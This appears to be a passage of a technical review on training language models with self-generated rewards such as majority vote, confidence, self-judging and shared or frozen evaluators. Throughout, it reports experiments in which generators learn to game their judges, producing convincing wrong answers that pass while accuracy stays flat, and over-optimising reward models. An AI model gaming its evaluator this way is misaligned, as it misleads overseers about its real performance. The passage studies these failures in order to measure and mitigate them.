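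Even when the majority answer is wrong, many individual rewards are correct. Suppose that of ten answers, three give the same wrong result, one is right, and the other six are wrong in six different ways. Majority vote wrongly rewards the three and wrongly gives the right answer nothing, but it correctly gives the other six nothing. In one experiment, only 37% of the majority answers were right at the start of training, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. The 92% overstates how well the method works, because most of the correct rewards are zeros for wrong answers. When the majority is wrong, the average update still favours the majority's wrong answer.

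Test-time reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answers on MATH-500 from 66.4% to 85.2%. Reinforcing the majority answer to each problem can't explain this by itself, because wrong majorities would stay wrong. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) attribute the improvement to the other problems in the batch. Training on any problem updates the weights used for all of them, and a problem's own votes account for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it.

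The effect on training therefore depends on how the errors add up across problems. If correct votes push the weights in a shared direction but each wrong vote pushes in its own direction, using 100 times as many problems in a batch multiplies the shared push by 100 and the combined error by only ten. Wilson and colleagues tested this on five models by computing one update from majority votes and another from true answers on the same text. They estimated the cosine between the two average updates, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. It was 1 within the margin of error for every model.

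They then changed the true labels for one model. Flipping 30% of them at random left the direction of the update intact, but flipping a similar share by a rule that favoured short wrong answers over long right ones gave a cosine of −0.13, so the model would have learned the wrong thing. Self-certainty, which favours confident text on every problem, had a cosine of 0.90. An off-the-shelf reward model had a cosine of 0.98, slightly below majority vote.

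After 20 steps of training with majority vote as the reward, Qwen3-4B-Base learned to solve problems it had not trained on. Among the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, the majority answer was wrong on 66 before training, and 13 of these had a right one afterwards. That is about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. Over all of MATH-500, training on true answers raised the accuracy of the majority answer from 74.7% to 84.5%, while training on votes raised it only to 77.2%. The gains in single-answer accuracy were much closer, at 23.7 percentage points with votes and 26.2 with true answers. Majority vote mostly taught the model to give on its first attempt an answer it could already have found by voting.

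Other experiments also found that sharpening on some problems improves answers to others. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) reports large gains in reasoning after a few steps of training on a single unlabelled problem. He and colleagues trained on 32 problems whose majority answers were almost all wrong and remained wrong, and accuracy still rose on two competitions. In a separate test, they trained on six problems one at a time, with average log-probability as the reward. The highest-scoring sample was wrong for most of the six, yet two other problems went from wrong to right. This was an easy test, because the model had also corrected those two problems when it trained on them directly.

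### How collapse spreads between problems

The reward does not explain why a model ends up giving one answer to all prompts, or why this happens only with large training sets. If training sharpened the model's answers to each problem separately, the model would end up with a different answer to each and still earn the maximum reward, because full agreement on each problem is enough. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) traces both effects to parameters shared across problems.

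In Ding's model there are N problems, each with two possible answers, plus and minus. The logit of plus on problem i is

zᵢ = uᵢ + λ · v

where uᵢ belongs to that problem alone and v is a parameter that all the problems share, such as a general preference for one answer. The number λ is the strength of the sharing. Under majority vote, zᵢ changes on average by

(η/N) · F(zᵢ) + η · λ² · (average of F over all problems)

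per step, where η is the step size and F is the push from a problem's own votes. With three votes, F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1), where p is the probability of plus.

Suppose half the problems favour plus with probability 0.6 and half favour minus with probability 0.6, so their pushes on v cancel. If chance then raises the probabilities of plus slightly, from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.62 and 0.42, the average of F becomes +0.009, and training pushes v further towards plus, increasing the imbalance. If the model is more certain and the probabilities rise from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.91 and 0.11, the average is −0.005, and training reduces the imbalance. Training switches from increasing the imbalance to reducing it when the preferred answer reaches a probability of 0.79.

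Collapse therefore depends on a race. Each problem becomes more certain at a speed proportional to 1/N, because training visits it less often in a larger set. The shared imbalance grows at a speed that does not depend on N. More problems leave the model uncertain for longer and give the imbalance more time to flip the minority. The critical number of problems is roughly

N_c = ln(1/δ)/(λ² · G)

where δ is the size of the initial random imbalance and G is larger for a less certain model. In simulations with λ = 0.1 and an initial probability of 0.62 for each preferred answer, the critical number was 536. In larger sets, every problem ended with the same answer and accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, while the voted reward rose to almost 1. That number happens to be close to the 512 problems at which Qwen3-1.7B-Base collapsed, but it depends on the chosen λ, and Ding did not test any pretrained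 language model.

Ding's theory does fit another result from Shafayat and colleagues. When they kept only the third of the DAPO problems on which the initial votes agreed most, reward hacking started much later. The theory may also explain how wrong votes can cancel early in training and still cause collapse in the end. Wilson and colleagues measured only nine steps, and found that the errors of different steps shared a small component and added up slightly faster than independent errors would. Ding's theory describes how a small shared error can grow.

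Ding tested the theory on a small Transformer that decides whether the first three of six digits have a larger sum than the last three. The network collapsed more often when there were more problems and when the starting model was less certain. A version that could not have a shared preference for plus or minus never collapsed, but collapse returned when such a preference was added back. This is good evidence that sharing causes the problem, but the theory predicted individual cases poorly. One network that was certain enough to be safe in theory still collapsed in 17 of 42 runs.

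A bonus for balancing the two answers across each batch also failed to protect accuracy. The network stopped giving the same answer every time, but it then followed another rule unrelated to the task and performed at chance.

### How much exploration prevents collapse

A right answer can disappear even if the problems don't influence each other. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an early period when only a minority of samples still have the right answer. After that period, a wrong majority is very hard to reverse. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) calculated how much exploration a single question needs. Exploration is any addition to training that keeps probability spread over several answers.

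Their simplest case has n possible answers. The reward for an answer is the probability that another sample agrees with it, and a term of strength c pulls all the answers towards equal probability. Suppose one answer is slightly more likely than the others, with probability 1/n + φ. The reward raises its logit by about φ/n per unit of training time, and the other term lowers it by c · φ. This advantage grows if c is below 1/n and shrinks if c is above it.

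A second threshold, for larger leads, is n/(4(n − 1)). With ten answers, the thresholds are 0.10 and 0.28. Below 0.10, one answer almost always comes to dominate, and above 0.28 all ten become equally likely. Between the two, the result depends on the starting probabilities. If one answer leads and the other nine are equally likely, keeping it from dominating takes an exploration strength of 0.18 when it has 20% of the probability and 0.27 when it has 40%, so less exploration is needed early in training. For majority vote with 16 samples, the thresholds are higher, at 0.36 and 0.77.

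Making all answers equally likely also removes any preference for the right one. A gentler method adds a bonus for rare answers, equal to a coefficient b times −log(the answer's share of the group). Near collapse, a typical group of G answers has G − 1 that agree and one that does not. Each majority answer gets 1 more in reward, and the odd answer gets b · log(G − 1) more in bonus. The odd answer therefore has the higher total if b is above 1/log(G − 1), which is 0.51 for groups of eight.

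This threshold applies when the bonus is added to the reward before GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. In the same group of eight, the standard deviation of the votes is 0.33, so the division triples the majority's advantage. A bonus added after the division is not tripled, so it must be about three times as large to reverse a collapse.

The prediction held when Hwang and Hwang trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 problems from MATH-500, with groups of eight and b = 0.6. Without a bonus, between 66% and 79% of the problems they counted had collapsed onto one answer after 200 steps. At most 2% collapsed when the bonus was added before the division, compared with between 62% and 77% when it was added after.

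### Why exploration cannot correct a wrong majority

A bonus for rare answers applies the same rule to right and wrong answers. Hwang and Hwang proved that this kind of exploration never changes how the answers rank by probability. Suppose a wrong answer A starts out more probable than the right answer B. Probabilities change continuously, so B would have to become as probable as A before overtaking it. The training rule applies identically to both answers, so from then on their probabilities would change in the same way. The equations also determine the past from the present, so the two answers would always have been equally probable. That contradicts A's initial lead, so B never becomes as probable as A.

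The proof requires a smooth training rule and covers only the average change on a single question. Randomness in the votes can still reorder nearly tied answers, and training on other problems can correct a wrong majority through the shared parameters, as in the 13 cases above. But exploration alone can only keep B among the samples.

This creates a trade-off between pass@1, the chance that a single answer is right, and pass@32, the chance that at least one of 32 is right. Hwang and Hwang also had a separately trained process reward model choose the best of 32 answers. The figures are percentages.

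| Training | pass@1 | pass@32 | Best of 32, chosen by the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.4 | – | 60.3 |
| Majority vote | 48.1 | 56.1 | 52.6 |
| Majority vote with bonus | 36.5 | 71.0 | 56.9 |

Training with majority vote alone gave the best single answers. Adding the bonus kept more right answers available but lost nearly all of that gain. When the evaluator chose the answer, the untrained model did best, followed by the model trained with the bonus and then the one trained with majority vote alone. The researchers had picked the problems so that half of the initial majority answers were wrong, so majority vote would probably do better on an ordinary test set.

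A reward can reliably correct wrong majorities only if it depends on whether an answer is right. *Checking the Checkers* cites an experiment that checked the majority answer with a proof in Lean. For three models, the average result over nine benchmarks matched the average from training on the true answers.

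## Can a model judge its own answers?

A model can learn from grading its own answers if it can recognise the right ones. That is most likely when checking an answer is much easier than finding it, or when the judge works out its own answer before grading. Otherwise, the generator can learn to write wrong answers that its judge accepts. Unlike a vote or a confidence score, a written judgment requires the model to read a finished answer as a separate task, so it can notice a mistake. But if the model made the mistake because it lacked some knowledge, it can miss the mistake for the same reason.

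### Self-Rewarding Language Models

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, used a single model as generator and judge. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 70B on two small data sets from Open Assistant, a public collection of human-written conversations. The first contained 3,200 good answers to imitate. The second taught the model to judge answers. To build it, the researchers took prompts with several answers that people had already ranked, and had an earlier version of the model write a justification and a score out of five for each answer. They kept only the judgments whose scores agreed with the human ranking, and trained on 1,630 of them.

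Each round of self-rewarding then had four steps:

1. A fixed model writes new prompts.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model grades each answer three times, with up to one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. The average is the answer's reward.
4. The answers with the highest and lowest rewards become a pair for DPO. If the rewards are equal, the prompt drops out.

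The first round produced 3,964 pairs and the second produced 6,942. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the win rate rose from 9.9% to 15.4% after the first round and to 20.4% after the second.

The judge's agreement with human rankings of held-out answers also rose over the two rounds of self-rewarding, from 78.7% to 81.7%, although neither round added examples of judging. The 1,630 selected human judgments had a larger effect, raising agreement from 65.1% to 78.7% before those rounds began.

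The average answer more than doubled in length, which may explain some of the higher win rate, since judges tend to favour long answers. Gains in mathematics and reasoning were smaller than in other subjects, and accuracy on the GSM8K maths benchmark fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) describes the same weakness in mathematics and has the model judge individual steps instead of whole answers. Most of the evidence for improvement came from GPT-4, another language model, though Yuan and colleagues' own blind comparisons on 50 prompts agreed with it. They called their results preliminary and expected the gains to level off.

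### Judging the judgments

Self-rewarding trains the model to write better answers, but any improvement in its judging is a side effect. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) added a third role, the meta-judge, to train the judging directly. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote seven answers to each prompt and graded each answer 11 times. The same model then took the answer whose scores varied most, compared its judgments of that answer in pairs, and chose the one it considered more accurate in each pair. DPO then trained the model on pairs of answers and pairs of judgments.

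To keep answers from growing longer, the researchers used the shortest answer scored near the top as the preferred one and the longest scored near the bottom as the rejected one. After four rounds, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 had risen from 22.9% to 39.4%. Ordinary self-rewarding with the same length control reached 35.5%, so the meta-judge added about four points.

Using a separate evaluator doesn't guarantee a better reward. When the researchers replaced the model's own grades in this set-up with scores from Starling-RM-34B, a much larger reward model, the win rate after one round was 24.6% instead of 27.9%. They suspected that the reward model favoured long answers.

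The meta-judge also developed a bias toward judgments that gave higher scores, choosing them 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. As a result, the judge's average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. Scores clustered near the maximum barely separate good answers from bad ones, and Razin and colleagues' experiments suggest that this slows training. The researchers stopped training the model's judging after the first two rounds and trained only its answers in the last two.

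### What the theoretical guarantee covers

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, proved a guarantee for a form of repeated self-rewarding in which the model never writes a judgment. Their reward is the logarithm of the probability the current model assigns to its own answer, which is one of the certainty rewards from the last section. In each round, the model writes n pairs of answers, and they train the next model on the differences in reward, using a loss similar to DPO's.

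The proof makes four assumptions:

- The class of models that training can choose from includes the exact solution to each round's objective.
- The model's most probable answer has a probability of at least c, for every prompt and in every round.
- The logarithm of that probability exceeds the runner-up's by at least γ.
- The KL penalty is weak, with a coefficient of order 1/√n or less.

The theorem then limits how often the model remains unsure. After T rounds, the share of prompts on which its most probable answer has a probability of 1 − δ or less is, with high probability and up to logarithmic factors, at most of order

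1/(γδ√n) · [1/√c + √κ₀/(1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)]

Here κ₀ is the average, over prompts, of one divided by the probability the original model gives its most probable answer. It is large when the original model gives even that answer a low probability.

The second term in the brackets shrinks with every round, which Fu and colleagues interpret as recovery from a poor start. But c is the minimum over all rounds, including the start, so κ₀ cannot exceed 1/c. The second term is therefore never larger than the first, and extra rounds can at most halve the bound.

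A more basic limit is that the theorem defines success by the model's confidence rather than by correctness, so a prompt counts as a success even if the model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.99. The guarantee is about how sharpening proceeds, so it doesn't show that a model's written judgments can identify right answers.

### Wrong answers that pass

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) tested whether written judgments track correctness during training. Qwen3-4B answered grade-school word problems from GSM8K with its reasoning mode off, in a format that allowed only a final answer and a brief trace of the work. These limits kept its accuracy near 20%, which left many wrong answers for a judge to catch.

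In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions and graded them without an answer key. Zhou then used DPO to train it to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. To measure true accuracy, Zhou graded its answers to 1,319 test questions against a key that the model never saw.

The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 0.716 to 0.938, averaged over three runs, while accuracy went from 0.209 to 0.202. In longer runs of five rounds, that share stayed near 0.9 and accuracy stayed flat. The wrong answers that passed after training were shorter on average than those that passed before, and were tidily structured but contained arithmetic errors.

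A judge that became more lenient during training could have produced the same numbers. To rule this out, Zhou froze the original judge and had it grade answers to 128 test questions from before and after training. It accepted 65% of the earlier wrong answers and 89% of the later ones, so the wrong answers themselves had become more convincing.

Zhou also repeated the training with the same algorithm and data, but rewarded answers for matching the answer key. The difference between the judge's pass rate and true accuracy then changed by less than 0.01, and accuracy rose by three percentage points. The inflation therefore came from rewarding the judge's verdicts, not from DPO. But even the correct reward raised accuracy only slightly in such a short run, so the experiment is better evidence of how quickly a generator can exploit a judge than of how much it could eventually learn from a good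 reward.

### Other judges make the same mistakes

The wrong answers also fooled models that had no part in the training. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers that each evaluator accepted in one run.

| Evaluator | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model itself | 65.1 | 90.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9 | 76.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0 | 56.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4 | 91.8 |
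| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma unanimously | 43.8 | 55.2 |

If the three judges in the last row made independent mistakes, they would all accept a wrong answer 47% of the time after training. They actually did so 55% of the time, and the average over three runs was 65%. Zhou's explanation is that every judge without an answer key responds to how plausible an answer looks. Training makes the wrong answers more plausible, so all the judges become more likely to accept them.

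Using the unanimous verdict as the reward raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which had no part in that reward, rose from 56% to 85%. A group of judges therefore offers limited protection if its members rely on the same cues.

### How large the gap can become

The judge's pass rate can exceed true accuracy only by accepting wrong answers. Let A be the accuracy, t the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The pass rate is

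p = A · t + (1 − A) · f

Subtracting A gives the gap between the pass rate and the accuracy:

p − A = (1 − A) · f − A · (1 − t)

Since f is at most 1 and the last term can only lower the gap, the gap is at most 1 − A. For Qwen3-4B before training, A was 0.209, f was 0.651 and t was 0.964, so the gap was 0.507. The largest possible gap was 0.791, and training brought it to 0.735.

The bound holds for any judge, because no judge can accept more than every answer. It gives the room for hacking but doesn't predict how much of that room training will use. Zhou compared several settings:

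| Setting | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K without reasoning | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K without reasoning | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 |
| Qwen3-4B, harder GSM8K variants with reasoning | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 |

In the last row, a test of factual questions, the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than were right, and no hacking appeared. With reasoning, the gap was small because few answers were wrong, though the judge still accepted 54% of those after training. That result comes from a single run.

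Low accuracy doesn't always lead to hacking either. When Gemma-3-12B was both generator and judge, its accuracy started at 0.24 in all five runs, but the pass rate rose substantially in only three. Llama-3.1-8B showed a weaker effect than the Qwen models. Its judge was strict from the start and accepted only 13% of its wrong answers.

Zhou's coding experiment suggests that these large gaps do not depend entirely on the artificial ban on reasoning. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each problem with full reasoning, and Zhou used the model's own verdicts to choose among them, without any training. Choosing among 16 attempts instead of taking a single one raised the gap from 0.20 to 0.59, but the share of chosen programs that passed the hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%. A weak judge can therefore mislead on a hard task even when the generator is free to reason.

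### Answering before grading

Telling the judge to solve the problem itself and reject doubtful answers didn't help much. On 128 questions, it still accepted 71.9% of the trained model's wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing, and to accept the candidate only if the two matched. The judge could still see the candidate, but it accepted only 1.2% of the wrong answers, and its own answer was right 97% of the time.

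Completely hiding the candidate worked about as well. On the full test set, the judge accepted about 1% of wrong answers both before and after training, and 97% of right ones.

A judge that answers independently accepts a wrong candidate only if it makes the same mistake. Its false acceptance rate therefore satisfies

f ≤ 1 − s

where s is the judge's own accuracy on the problems that the generator got wrong. With Qwen3-4B's accuracy of 0.93, this limit is about 0.07. The 71.9% figure is ten times higher, so the judge can't have been solving the problems independently, even though the prompt told it to. Zhou calls this anchoring, meaning that the sight of a candidate answer pulls the judge towards it.

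Extra computation may explain part of the improvement. Without reasoning, the generator solved about 30% of the 128 questions, so a judge that solved 97% of them was far more capable. In the experiment with Gemma as generator, the judge that saw the candidate could write at most 256 tokens, while the judge that didn't see it could reason for up to 2,048 tokens.

If the judge were no more capable than the generator and had no more reasoning budget, comparing their answers would amount to checking whether two samples agree. That is close to the majority-vote reward, which can reinforce errors that the samples share until the model collapses.

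Training the generator with the verdict of the judge that couldn't see the candidate answer as the reward prevented hacking. Over three runs, this judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers to the 128 test questions, but the generator's accuracy stayed roughly flat. The method also needs answers that a program can match exactly. Zhou leaves open how a judge could commit to an answer in advance for tasks such as writing an essay.

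### Do judges favour their own text?

Language models often rate their own answers above other models' answers, but their own may be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's scores for its own answers with reference judgments of the same answers, and counts only the difference as bias.

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used questions with known answers. Eleven models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, compared their own answers with those of seven other models in mathematics, factual knowledge and coding. Models that solved more problems were also more accurate judges, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90. They also chose their own answers more often, and those answers were usually better.

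The largest Qwen2.5 model, with 72 billion parameters, judged pairs of MATH-500 answers in which exactly one was right. When it chose its own answer, that answer was correct 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose it 86% of the time.

The two figures are compatible because the model's own answer was rarely the wrong one. For example, suppose its answer is right in 96 of 100 such pairs, and the model chooses it every time. If the model also chooses its own answer in 86% of the other four, it is still correct about 97% of the times it chooses its own answer. When the models reasoned in writing before giving a verdict, they chose their own wrong answers less often.

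Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, doubt that judges vote for their own wrong answers mainly out of favouritism, because a model that gets a question wrong is probably also bad at judging other models' answers to it. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and measured how much less often the judge voted for the replacement.

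Across 16 models and nine data sets, this comparison accounted for an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, and about half of the earlier results lost statistical significance. Some bias remained. On AlpacaEval, Gemma-2-9B preferred its own worse answers 43.5% of the time, 22.9 percentage points more often than it preferred other models' worse answers. On a reading test, Llama-3.1-8B preferred its own worse answers less often than it preferred those of other models.

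Clear criteria seem to reduce a model's bias toward its own answers. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) measured this bias on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, where Gemma-4B overestimated its own score by nearly 11 points. Llama models showed no strong preference for themselves. The bias was comparatively low on criteria about following instructions, which are easier to verify.

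When a model rewards its own answers, an equal preference for everything it wrote cancels out in training, because all the candidates come from that model. The harm comes from ranking its wrong answers above its right ones. This problem remains even if Roytburg and colleagues are right that judges are mostly uncertain rather than biased, because the judge is least reliable on the questions that the generator gets wrong.

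### Tasks that are easy to check

In Countdown, the arithmetic task that He and colleagues used, an expression for the target number contains everything the judge needs to check it. But when the answer to one of Zhou's word problems is just a final number, the judge has to solve the problem to know whether the number is right.

He and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 4,000 Countdown problems. Both became much more accurate with self-verification as the reward than with a reward for confident answers. The share of correct verdicts fell around step 200 as the generator began to exploit the judge, but then recovered and settled above one half.

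That recovery alone doesn't prove that the judge improved, because even a judge that accepts every answer is correct more often as the generator gets more answers right. True accuracy also kept rising throughout, unlike in Zhou's experiment, and that is better evidence.

The judge still had to follow its instructions. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model learned with only one of two verification prompts, while the instruction-tuned version learned with both, and its accuracy rose from just over 60% to more than 80%.

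### Self-judgment as a small part of the reward

*StraTA* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) limits the harm a bad judgment can do. It trains agents on many-step tasks, such as moving objects in a simulated home or buying a product on a simulated shopping site. The model first writes a strategy and then acts on it, and the environment gives a reward at the end based on the outcome.

Afterwards, the same model rereads the episode and flags any step that neither followed the strategy nor helped with the task. Each flagged step loses 0.1 of its reward. If success earns 1 and failure 0, fooling the judge is worth far less than completing the task.

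In a test with a 3-billion-parameter model, adding these penalties raised the success rate on the shopping site from 64.0% to 66.7%. Success on the household tasks rose from 79.0% to 81.9%, a gain within the variation between runs. When the agent also tried a wider range of strategies, the penalties helped more on the shopping site, raising success from 64.6% to 73.4%, but household success barely changed.

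The small weight only partly protects against the judge's mistakes. Xue and colleagues use a training method based on GRPO. When every attempt in a group succeeds, the outcome rewards are equal, so most of the remaining difference in reward can come from the judge's penalties. Dividing by the group's standard deviation then enlarges those penalties, and a mistaken flag can have a much larger effect than its weight suggests.

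### When self-judgment is likely to work

Some methods fail when the judge can't do the check they require. In Zhou's coding experiment, having the judge answer first reduced the gap from 0.38 to 0.23 for a judge with 8 billion parameters, but increased it from 0.59 to 0.64 for one with 1.7 billion, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) likewise found, across 12 pairings of judge and generator, that hacking was less severe when the judge was more accurate (rank correlation −0.69). The pairings were too few to tell whether the judge's accuracy or its lead over the generator mattered more.

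The generator's error rate also matters. Before training, a developer can have the judge grade a few hundred answers with known labels and measure the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted. This share was 0.51 for Qwen3-4B on GSM8K without reasoning and 0.31 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model on code. In Zhou's experiments, settings with higher shares generally had larger gaps.

Measuring the judge's false acceptance rate once, at the start, is not enough, because training can raise it, and the Gemma runs had different outcomes from the same starting point. Repeating the measurement during training would reveal a growing gap between the judge's verdicts and the correct labels. For open-ended answers, which have no answer key, people would have to provide the labels, since another language model may accept the same convincing mistakes.

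## Should the evaluator be frozen, refreshed or share the generator's weights?

Freezing the evaluator during a training run is usually the safest choice, because training the generator then can't change how the evaluator scores answers. But the generator can still exploit a frozen evaluator's errors, and the scores become less reliable as the generator's answers change. New labels from people, tests or other outside sources can correct these problems. An evaluator that labels its own training data or shares the generator's weights needs these outside checks even more.

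### Exploiting the evaluator and rewriting it

A generator can exploit the evaluator by finding poor answers that score well, which raises its reward without improving its answers. This can happen even with a frozen evaluator. If the two share trainable weights, training the generator can also change the evaluator, so that the same answer gets a different score later.

It may seem that rewriting is impossible if the optimiser treats each reward as a fixed number. To see why it isn't, write r_θ(y) for the score of answer y, where θ stands for the weights that the generator and evaluator share. The average reward is Σ π_θ(y) · r_θ(y), and its gradient has two parts:

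Σ r_θ(y) · ∇π_θ(y) + Σ π_θ(y) · ∇r_θ(y)

The first part makes high-scoring answers more probable. The second changes the weights so that the scores themselves go up. Developers remove the second part with a stop-gradient, an instruction to treat the reward as a constant when computing the update. But the first part still changes θ by some amount Δθ, and the evaluator also uses θ. The score of answer y therefore becomes roughly

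r_θ(y) + ∇r_θ(y) · Δθ

The stop-gradient keeps the optimiser from aiming at this change, but the change still happens as a side effect.

For example, suppose a model chooses between a formal and an informal answer of equal quality, and a single weight s controls its preference for formal text. As a generator, it gives the formal answer a logit that is higher by s. As a judge, it gives the formal answer a score that is higher by 0.1 · s. When s is 1, the formal answer has a probability of 0.73 and scores 0.10 higher. One training step of size 10 raises s to 1.20. The probability rises to 0.77 and the difference in scores widens to 0.12, so the next step raises s by more. With a frozen judge, the difference would have stayed at 0.10.

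Training the generator can also improve an evaluator that shares its weights. In Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding experiment, the model became a better judge without further training in judging. Developers can detect whether the evaluator has improved or worsened by having it regrade a fixed set of labelled answers at every checkpoint. If it ranks those answers as well as before, but the generator's new answers score higher without being better, the generator is exploiting the evaluator.

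### Over-optimisation against a frozen evaluator

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured exploitation systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). A large reward model stood in for people, and smaller reward models learned from its labels. When the researchers trained a generator on a smaller model's scores, the large model's score, which they called the gold score, first rose and then fell. Researchers call this over-optimisation. The gold score followed the formula

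gold score = d · (α − β · log d)

where d is the square root of the generator's KL divergence from its starting point, and α and β depend on the reward model. With made-up values of 1 for α and 1/3 for β, the gold score peaks at about 2.5 when the divergence is 55 nats, and it is back to zero at about 400 nats.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the same rise and fall with a judge that grades against rubrics. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, both this judge and a stronger one, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded answers to a separate set of medical questions. The stronger judge cost 20 times as much, which made it too expensive to grade every training answer.

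The scores from the training judge and the stronger judge both rose until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2%. By step 600, the stronger judge's score had fallen to about 28%, while the training judge's had risen to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

The stronger judge can be wrong too, but a constant bias would not make its scores fall when they should rise. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* avoids the problem by training on GSM8K, where an answer key can replace the stronger judge. The training judge again accepted more and more answers while accuracy on held-out problems stayed flat or fell.

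Yang and colleagues suspect that fixed criteria make exploitation easy. Many rubrics include the same general criteria, such as "well-organized", so a generator that opens every answer with a bulleted summary can earn those points on every prompt. Their remedy, rubric dropout, leaves out a random subset of the criteria at each step. All answers to the same prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable.

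Dropping criteria independently works less well when several criteria in a rubric overlap. If three criteria measure the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being left out, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. Grouping similar criteria and dropping them together raises this to 50%.

Late in training, the average score from the stronger judge on science questions was 57.4% with about half the criteria dropped individually, compared with 50.4% without dropout. The score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without dropout, so dropout slowed the exploitation but did not stop it. Dropout made no difference to the smallest model's medical score.

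A KL penalty limits how far the generator can move from its starting model, but it may not improve the result. Gao and colleagues found that it worked much like stopping training earlier. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that the penalty did not improve performance and that the generator was trained without it.

### How much of the reward is real?

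How much a generator exploits its evaluator depends heavily on the evaluator. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three judges in training computer-use agents, which operate software by clicking and typing. The judges decided from screenshots whether the agent had completed its task. A program also checked every attempt against fixed rules, but its results affected the reward only in the rule-based run.

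The table shows changes over 75 training steps for Qwen3-VL-8B, in percentage points, averaged over three kinds of software. The unconfirmed gain is the part of the rise in the reward's pass rate that the rules did not confirm. The last column gives the success rate on test tasks according to the rules, in percent.

| Reward | Rise in its own pass rate | Rise according to the rules | Unconfirmed gain | Test success |
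|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 | 4.2 | 31.6 |
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 | 25.0 | 25.1 |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | 2.9 | 25.6 |
| The rules themselves | 16.0 | 16.0 | 0 | 30.2 |

With CUAJudge, five sixths of the apparent improvement was unconfirmed. But a small unconfirmed gain doesn't guarantee a good agent. OS-Themis had the smallest unconfirmed gain of the three judges, yet its agent did barely better on the test tasks than CUAJudge's agent.

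Before training, Wan and colleagues used about 1,000 attempts labelled by the rules to learn how to combine SeekJudge's separate ratings into one score. This may explain part of its agreement with the rules, although SeekJudge beat the rule-based reward even without this step in one test with another model.

The rules are sometimes wrong too. On a different set of tasks, a person reviewed 71 cases where the rules and another judge disagreed, and sided with the judge in 48 of them. So some of the unconfirmed gains may be real.

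### Frozen and shared judges compared

Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, compared frozen and shared judges for image generation, not text generation. The models they trained can both create images and answer questions about them, so a model can judge whether its own image fits the prompt. The reward was the judge's logit for the word "Yes".

In one version, the judge used the generator's current weights as they were being trained, while in the other it used a frozen copy of the starting weights. Both versions had a stop-gradient on the reward and trained the same parts of the generator. Three outside scorers, trained on human preferences, measured quality without affecting the reward.

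The model's own reward rose while its benchmark scores fell, whether the judge was frozen or shared the generator's weights. On GenEval, which measures how well images match their prompts, the generator lost 7.6 points with the frozen judge and 9.4 with the shared one. On a second benchmark, it lost 3.0 and 3.9 points, respectively. Freezing the judge therefore prevented only about a fifth of the loss, and most of the loss came from the generator exploiting the judge.

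Chen and Pan tested whether the shared judge itself had changed, using pairs of good and bad images they had made before training. Both judges started at 0.81 on a measure of how often they ranked the good image above the bad one, where 0.5 is chance. The shared judge's score fell to 0.63, while the frozen judge's stayed the same. The gap between self-reward and outside scores was also larger in all five runs with a shared judge than in any of the five with a frozen one.

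The images still looked normal and varied, but they no longer matched their prompts. For example, a cat meant to be looking out of a window faced the viewer, and a white truck became a van. Checking for garbled or repetitive output would not have revealed the problem.

A control experiment rewarded the model for how well it removed noise from its own images. The images became less varied, but the GenEval score changed by only 0.2 to 0.3 points. A model can therefore train on its own reward without this loss of quality, and the harm depends on which errors the reward allows.

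### Evidence from text

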